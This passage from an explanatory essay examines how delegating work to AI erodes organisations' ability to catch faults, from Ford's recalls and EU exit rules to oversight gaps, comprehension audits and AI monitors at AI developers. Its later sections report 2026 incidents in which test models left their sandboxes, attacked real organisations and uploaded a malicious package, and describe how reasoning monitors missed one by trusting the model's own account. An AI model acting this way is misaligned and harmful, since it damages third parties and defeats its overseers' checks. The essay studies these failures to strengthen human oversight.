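But they were only one of many changes. Ford says it also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, put engineering, manufacturing and suppliers under one executive, and rebuilt its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, the car's screens and media systems, where hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios could have mattered more than an engineer's memory of old mechanical failures. Some problems in the survey also have little to do with faulty engineering. Better cupholders, for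 example, were the biggest single source of improvement across the industry.

Many defects that appear with age don't show up within ninety days, and Ford's record on those looks worse. Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026) reports 153 Ford recalls in 2025, more than twice the previous record for any carmaker. Ford issued fewer in the first part of 2026, but those 34 recalls already covered 9.8 million vehicles. In December, Ford recalled another 704,152 vehicles because exhaust fumes could enter the cabin, and said two deaths might be linked to the defect, according to Kanchwala's *Ford Recalls Over 7 Lakh Vehicles In US Over Toxic Exhaust Leak*.

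These recalls don't show that the veterans failed. Galhotra describes recalls as a "lagging indicator", and a car recalled today may have been designed before any of them arrived. The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* predicts that it will take another couple of years to find out whether they fixed the problem. Ford could get a better answer from its own records by comparing the number of defects, at the same age, in parts that got a specialist early and similar parts that got one later.

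### Why there were veterans to hire

Ford began hiring about four years after the 2019 cuts. An engineer who left at 58 would have been 62 by then and might have welcomed an offer. If Ford had noticed the problem ten years later, the same engineer would have been 72. Ford could also recruit from suppliers and other carmakers, which still employed people with similar experience. If they had all cut their experts at the same time, Ford would have been competing for a few retirees. The falling number of openings for beginners makes such a shortage more likely in future.

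Ford also had a financial motive. According to Rogelberg, recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each veteran cost $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, all 350 would cost $70 million, or about 1.5 per cent of that. Ford could see from its recall costs that experience was worth paying for, even without a theory of skill erosion. An insurer whose claims system underpays customers has no comparable cost to alert it to the problem.

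### What a rehiring rate leaves out

Cases such as Ford's attract attention because the company changed course. Careerminds, SHL and Gartner published surveys in 2026 that looked for a broader pattern of rehiring after AI-related cuts. Careerminds sells employers a service that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, SHL sells them tests for selecting staff, and Gartner sells them research and advice. Each company stands to gain when employers worry about badly planned layoffs, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

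A rehiring rate doesn't measure how many organisations could take work back. Suppose 100 firms dismiss staff because of AI, and a year later 40 have rehired some of them. Among the other 60, perhaps 35 have a system that works well, 15 want to reverse the change but can't find or afford the people, and 10 have a faulty system and haven't noticed. A survey would find a rehiring rate of 40 per cent, the same as if all 60 systems worked perfectly. The 10 firms with unnoticed faults are in the most danger, and they would probably tell the interviewer that they were satisfied.

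Counting firms instead of jobs can also overstate how much rehiring took place. A firm that dismissed 100 people and rehired five counts as one that rehired, though it restored only 5 per cent of the jobs. The new employees may be paid less and have less experience than those who left. Surveys also miss firms that closed because of a bad decision.

A high rate would still be encouraging, because it would show that many employers can correct a recent mistake while former staff are available and remember the work. It would not show what would happen after ten years of delegation. Researchers could learn more about that by asking employers when they last ran the function without the system, for how long, and how many errors they made.

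### Exit plans for outsourced technology

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, most insurers and many other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services for a critical or important function must have a strategy for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its service to clients. It must write down an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

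This would help an insurer whose AI supplier went bankrupt or whose system began to misbehave. The insurer would know where its data were and who could take over, and its contract would give it time to switch. But the article doesn't specifically require a test of whether employees can do the work themselves. An insurer could plan to replace one company's claims system with another's and never ask an adjuster to settle a claim by hand. That plan is reasonable if the fault is limited to one supplier, but poor if the replacement runs on a similar model and makes similar mistakes. DORA also requires regular tests of business continuity plans, but the scenarios it names are cyberattacks and switching to backup systems.

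AccComp's case shows how a planned exit can go wrong. The company chose when to leave and had a replacement system ready, but it had no one who could list everything the old program did. It would probably have passed a test that checked only whether the data had arrived and the new system worked.

### Capability debris

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "AI debris" for whatever remains in an institution after it withdraws an AI system, such as corrupted records, procedures that still assume the system's output, and people harmed by its decisions. One of the paper's six categories is capability debris, the loss of human judgement and expertise caused by adopting the system. To check for it, an evaluator asks whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system, which is very close to asking whether the organisation could take the work back.

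Frimpong then sets out a protocol for withdrawing a system, with steps numbered 0 to 12. Step 6 is to assess capability debris. The evidence for this step is a training gap assessment, operator interviews, a review of decision quality, signs of deskilling, and a table of which staff can do what.

Most of this evidence could be misleading. Before 2015, AccComp's accountants would have said in an interview that everything was fine, and a skills table would have listed several of them under fixed assets. A review of their decisions would have found excellent reports, because the program wrote them. Elsewhere in the paper, Frimpong suggests looking at error rates when people work manually. That would be a real test, but step 6 doesn't require it, so an organisation could complete the step without watching anyone do the job.

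The protocol also begins only after an organisation has decided to withdraw a system. If the organisation learns then that nobody can do the work, it can plan the recovery but can no longer prevent the loss. The same questions would be more useful if the organisation asked them each time it renewed the contract.

Frimpong has not tested the protocol, and neither of the paper's two cases documents capability debris. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and no independent account shows what happened to recruiters' judgement afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Records of the scandal establish lasting harm and a loss of public trust, but Frimpong gives no evidence on whether officials could still assess claims unaided.

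Frimpong acknowledges that an organisation might avoid such an exercise because it would produce evidence against itself. Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers demand it and organisations that report problems in good faith get some legal protection.

Neither DORA's exit rule nor the protocol requires proof that people can do the work. A regulator could add such a test to either, for example by making insurers switch off their claims systems and check what their adjusters can settle. A single day would not be enough, because the test has to include work that comes up rarely, such as the annual accounts or the claims that follow a major storm. AccComp's accountants could have passed a short exercise on routine depreciation and still not known that anyone had to allocate the differences. Somebody other than the system's supplier also has to list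 what the system does.

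## What AI developers' own records show about human understanding

A mistake in an AI developer's research code may be harder to correct than a fault in an insurer's claims system, where the insurer can reopen old files. The mistake can affect the next model, which may then help build the one after that. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that removing such a flaw can require retraining the model, and that people may never detect it.

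In a fictional example, a team of five uses coding agents to build a program that trains many versions of a model and scores each one on accuracy, older tests and safety. The program automatically passes the version with the best combined score to other teams. The team's leader thinks it ignores any version whose run stopped early, but it fills in the missing scores with the median of the others, so a version that crashed before its safety test could be selected. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the program, and it had passed its automated tests. When an auditor asks whether a partly tested version has ever been selected, nobody knows.

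A programmer could correct this mistake quickly before the program picked a wrong version. Once other teams had built on that version, they would have to work out what came from it and perhaps retrain a model. The chance to correct the mistake could therefore pass before anyone asked about it.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an AI system's code for errors. The "oversight gap" is the oversight the research needs minus the oversight people achieve.

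Suppose a research team makes 1,000 changes a week that need careful review and reviews 800 of them, leaving 200 unreviewed. With AI, it makes 3,000 such changes and reviews 1,500. The team now reviews almost twice as many changes, but the number left unreviewed has grown to 1,500. If the AI made so few mistakes that only half of the 3,000 changes needed careful review, reviewing 1,500 would be enough.

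Chan and colleagues describe several ways in which automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it, although they may spend that time making models more capable instead. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Better AI systems may also make fewer mistakes than people. They compare automation to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in assembly language and still get roughly what they intended.

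The compiler analogy is the best argument for not reading the code, but programmers can ignore a compiler's output because compilers rarely make mistakes. A coding agent can misunderstand a request, or pass a test without doing the work, so people can safely stop reading its code only if it becomes much more dependable.

Automation could also widen the gap. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot errors. Agents produce more experiments and code than people can review, and some of their results may be harder to understand. If progress speeds up, each decision may matter more and people will have less time to make it.

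Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track these effects. Six of them bear most directly on noticing faults.

| Metric | Possible sign of a wider gap |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time reviewing AI output while the output grows |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | More defects, or longer delays before anyone finds them |
| Tests with an AI system told to sabotage research | Oversight systems catch a smaller share of attempts |
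| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | More attempts, or more serious ones |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | More high-stakes actions on the list |
| Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Fewer experienced people |

The delay in finding defects would be the most useful figure for the argument about lost staff. A company that recorded it could see whether defects last longer in work that nobody has reviewed. The delay is also one of the hardest figures to collect, because people have to agree on what counts as a defect and track which parts of the work AI produced.

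### What the automation figures measure

AI now writes most of the new code at three leading developers, according to figures that Bodkin and colleagues collected. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, a figure from the same body of work as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Greg Brockman put OpenAI's figure at 80 per cent. Google reported 75 per cent, and said engineers approved all of that code. Earlier in the year, Chan and colleagues had cited 50 per cent for Google.

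The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much practice engineers have lost. If engineers wrote as much by hand as before and AI added four times that amount, AI would account for 80 per cent of the code, but the engineers would have lost no practice. However, Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he had met were "handing over almost all their coding to AI".

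Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring delegation. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work. This is not full delegation, because a person is still involved in everything Claude leads. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work.

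OpenAI measures how much its agents work and how often they succeed. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that agents worked less than people in its research organisation before June 2026, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. At that ratio, a researcher who spent half of every day on review could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes.

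OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covered October. Working without human help, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models.

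These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Work that passed its tests but contained a hidden fault would probably have counted as a success. The high score for monitoring training runs is also a concern, because people learn what normal training looks like partly by watching runs. If researchers first hand over whatever agents do best, they may stop watching runs before they stop writing difficult code.

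People still do much of the work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic between August and October, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to Globaia, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

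None of these figures shows that staff numbers have fallen. OpenAI's September report gives no headcount, and agents can do a growing share of the work without anyone leaving. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside groups count the researchers at each developer. They also expect people to become more valuable until automation is complete, because progress will depend on the tasks that AI can't do. A company might therefore keep hiring while each employee supervises more and more work. So there is little evidence that employees are leaving AI developers, which is the first step of the argument. If these companies are losing the ability to notice faults, the more likely reason is that current employees no longer look closely.

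### Researchers who seldom read the code

Bodkin and colleagues quote three employees of AI developers who describe this loss of understanding. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said that colleagues were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, and that they now had little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's model, read what another had produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

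Three people are too few to generalize from, and Selsam was writing a statement about the risks of AI. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, described the company's way of working in similar terms. In July, Cherny set out a series of steps in AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage agents by exception, intervening only when something seems wrong. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. Management by exception works for faults that set off an alarm, but the half-tested model in Bodkin and colleagues' example would not have set one off.

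According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI attributes this to agents that are good at troubleshooting, which surely helps researchers who need an answer late at night.

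Office hours may also have helped people notice faults. A specialist who hears the same complaint from ten researchers in a week may realise that their problems share a cause, and newcomers who listen learn how the system tends to fail. If the ten researchers each ask an agent instead, nobody hears all the complaints unless someone searches the logs. Newcomers may also learn less from an agent's answer, as the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did.

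### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, to measure what reviewers do. They covered 2,135 code collections from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

The typical regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in early 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. People continued to review about four in five of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. But the comments they left fell from about four per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to about 1.8 by June 2026, or 1.4 on changes with traces of AI use.

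Together, these numbers imply about 25 comments on a typical contributor's code in early 2024 and between 25 and 32 in the later quarter. The calculation is rough because the two measures cover different groups of contributors, but reviewers seem to be giving about the same total attention to almost three times as much code. This is how the oversight gap grows in the example of the research team.

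Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30 per cent by 2026. The fall was smaller, to about 40 per cent, among projects active throughout. Over the same period, the 42 accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent.

Comments are an indirect measure of understanding. The line counts include files that software generated, which reviewers may have no reason to discuss. If AI tools catch simple mistakes first, people also have less to comment on. Comments became rarer even on changes with no trace of AI, which could be because much AI use leaves no trace or because programmers' work has changed in some other way. Anthropic and OpenAI may also review their private code more carefully than these projects do, or less.

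### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose and study a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change in how a company trains its models. They then spend up to ninety minutes questioning the researchers responsible, as in a doctoral defense. The researchers get too little notice to cram and may not use AI to work out their answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly.

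If the researchers fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on their work until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases. The proposal would also give people who build on a former colleague's work a fixed period, perhaps two months for an important system, to show that they understand it. AccComp, the accounting firm, had no such rule when its expert on fixed assets left.

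Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of a company's projects would fail and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance, and the auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99 per cent.

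Random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to catch a particular fault. If a company had 1,000 projects in a quarter, 17 random audits would have a 1.7 per cent chance of including the one that might promote a half-tested model. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some projects because of warning signs. In their fictional case, the auditors picked a team because its output had tripled while comments per line had fallen.

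No AI developer has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months and use about 150 hours of the company's staff time. That is a small expense for companies whose researchers, according to Udinmwen, use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Competition and conflicts of interest are more serious obstacles, because a company trying to stay ahead has a reason to weaken the audits, and auditors who need its permission to return have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour compulsory audits by auditors the company does not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither has promised to let them test what employees understand.

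A team could also pass and still have little take-back capacity, because people who can explain a program may not be able to write one like it without AI. In July, OpenAI came fairly close to testing its ability to stop when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its most capable model, and other models used about 85 per cent of the computing capacity this freed. OpenAI showed that it could interrupt training at short notice, but it did not report asking researchers to work without coding agents, so nobody outside the company knows how well they could do so.

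### Who first noticed the 2026 incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three, the earliest dating from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

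In each test, testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

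In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident, from January. Its staff had found the records in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which the company had been talking to about an outside review of the first three incidents.

| Who or what might have noticed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, and Irregular, the partner that built the tests | Neither knew that the tests had internet access |
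| The organisations that the models entered | The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed |
| PyPI's automated security | It removed the malicious package, which was online for about an hour |
| The models | One stopped its attack; the others named in July did not |
| OpenAI's disclosure | It prompted the search that found three incidents |
| Preparation for METR's review | It led to the discovery of the fourth |

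No employee of Anthropic or Irregular caught the first three incidents as they happened. The earliest of them went unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. PyPI's software worked without prompting, but it didn't lead Anthropic to the cause. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute did better in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

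Anthropic had these transcripts all along and says both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Once people had a reason to look, they found three incidents within a day. They might have looked months earlier if reading a sample of the transcripts had been somebody's job. But Anthropic doesn't report having cut anyone who used to read such transcripts, so these incidents don't show that losing staff delays correction.

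Quicker human review would have prevented only some of the harm. The malicious package was online for about an hour, so someone who read the log the next morning could have warned its victims but not protected them. However, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left time for a live monitor or an attentive person to intervene.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Its researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 carried on even when the signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in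 a biased way. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. Finding the transcripts took a day, but skilled people took several weeks to recognise how serious the misbehavior was.

### AI monitors in place of staff

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) notes that the search found no incidents beyond those four, all of which occurred in tests from the same partner.

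People could not have done this by reading the transcripts. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million would take about 380 people a full year to read, and the full set would take about 20,000 people. AI monitors also aren't subject to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. And because agents leave full logs, a monitor can see much more of their work than a manager sees of an employee's.

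The miss rate of such a search is harder to estimate. It found all four known incidents, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. Because Claude did the second review, faults that Claude tends to overlook could remain among the millions of transcripts that no person will read.

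Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behavior. The classifiers it uses with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and another set would have blocked two. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because they treated the model's statement that its environment was simulated as true.

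Anthropic's own staff had relied on the same kind of statement in July. Goel and colleagues' results support the usual concern about AI monitors, that similar models make similar mistakes. But in this case people and a monitor made much the same mistake because both relied on the model's account of itself. Having more readers of that account might not have helped. The researchers made progress when they looked for evidence that did not depend on it.

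Monitors also miss activity they are not connected to. Anthropic ran the models in its tests without the monitoring it normally uses for released models. Its first search in July relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed the set containing the January incident. METR (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when METR's testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

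A company therefore still needs people who know which systems it has, which of them a monitor covers and what an alarm means. These people also need to understand the monitor. Bodkin and colleagues point out that systems for controlling AI are also code, and that people must understand that code for the systems to be reliable. If AI writes most of a company's code, it may well write much of the monitor's code too.

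AI monitors can probably replace most of the reading that employees would otherwise do, and can read far more. They are a weaker substitute for a specialist who would ask why a set of transcripts is missing, and they don't help researchers keep their skills.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models, which covered the period to 15 July, was less reassuring than its verdict in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. At least two of the four incidents had taken place by 15 July, but Anthropic had not yet found any of them.

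METR examined that judgement in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

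METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the overly favourable impression left by the published report because Anthropic had shown it the examples, but a developer with more to hide could refuse to share them.

The limited capability of current models protects people only until more capable models arrive, and METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. As this protection weakens, Anthropic will depend more on its monitors and on employees who understand what its agents have built. METR has begun to test the monitors, but no leading developer has published a measure of how well its employees understand its agents' work.
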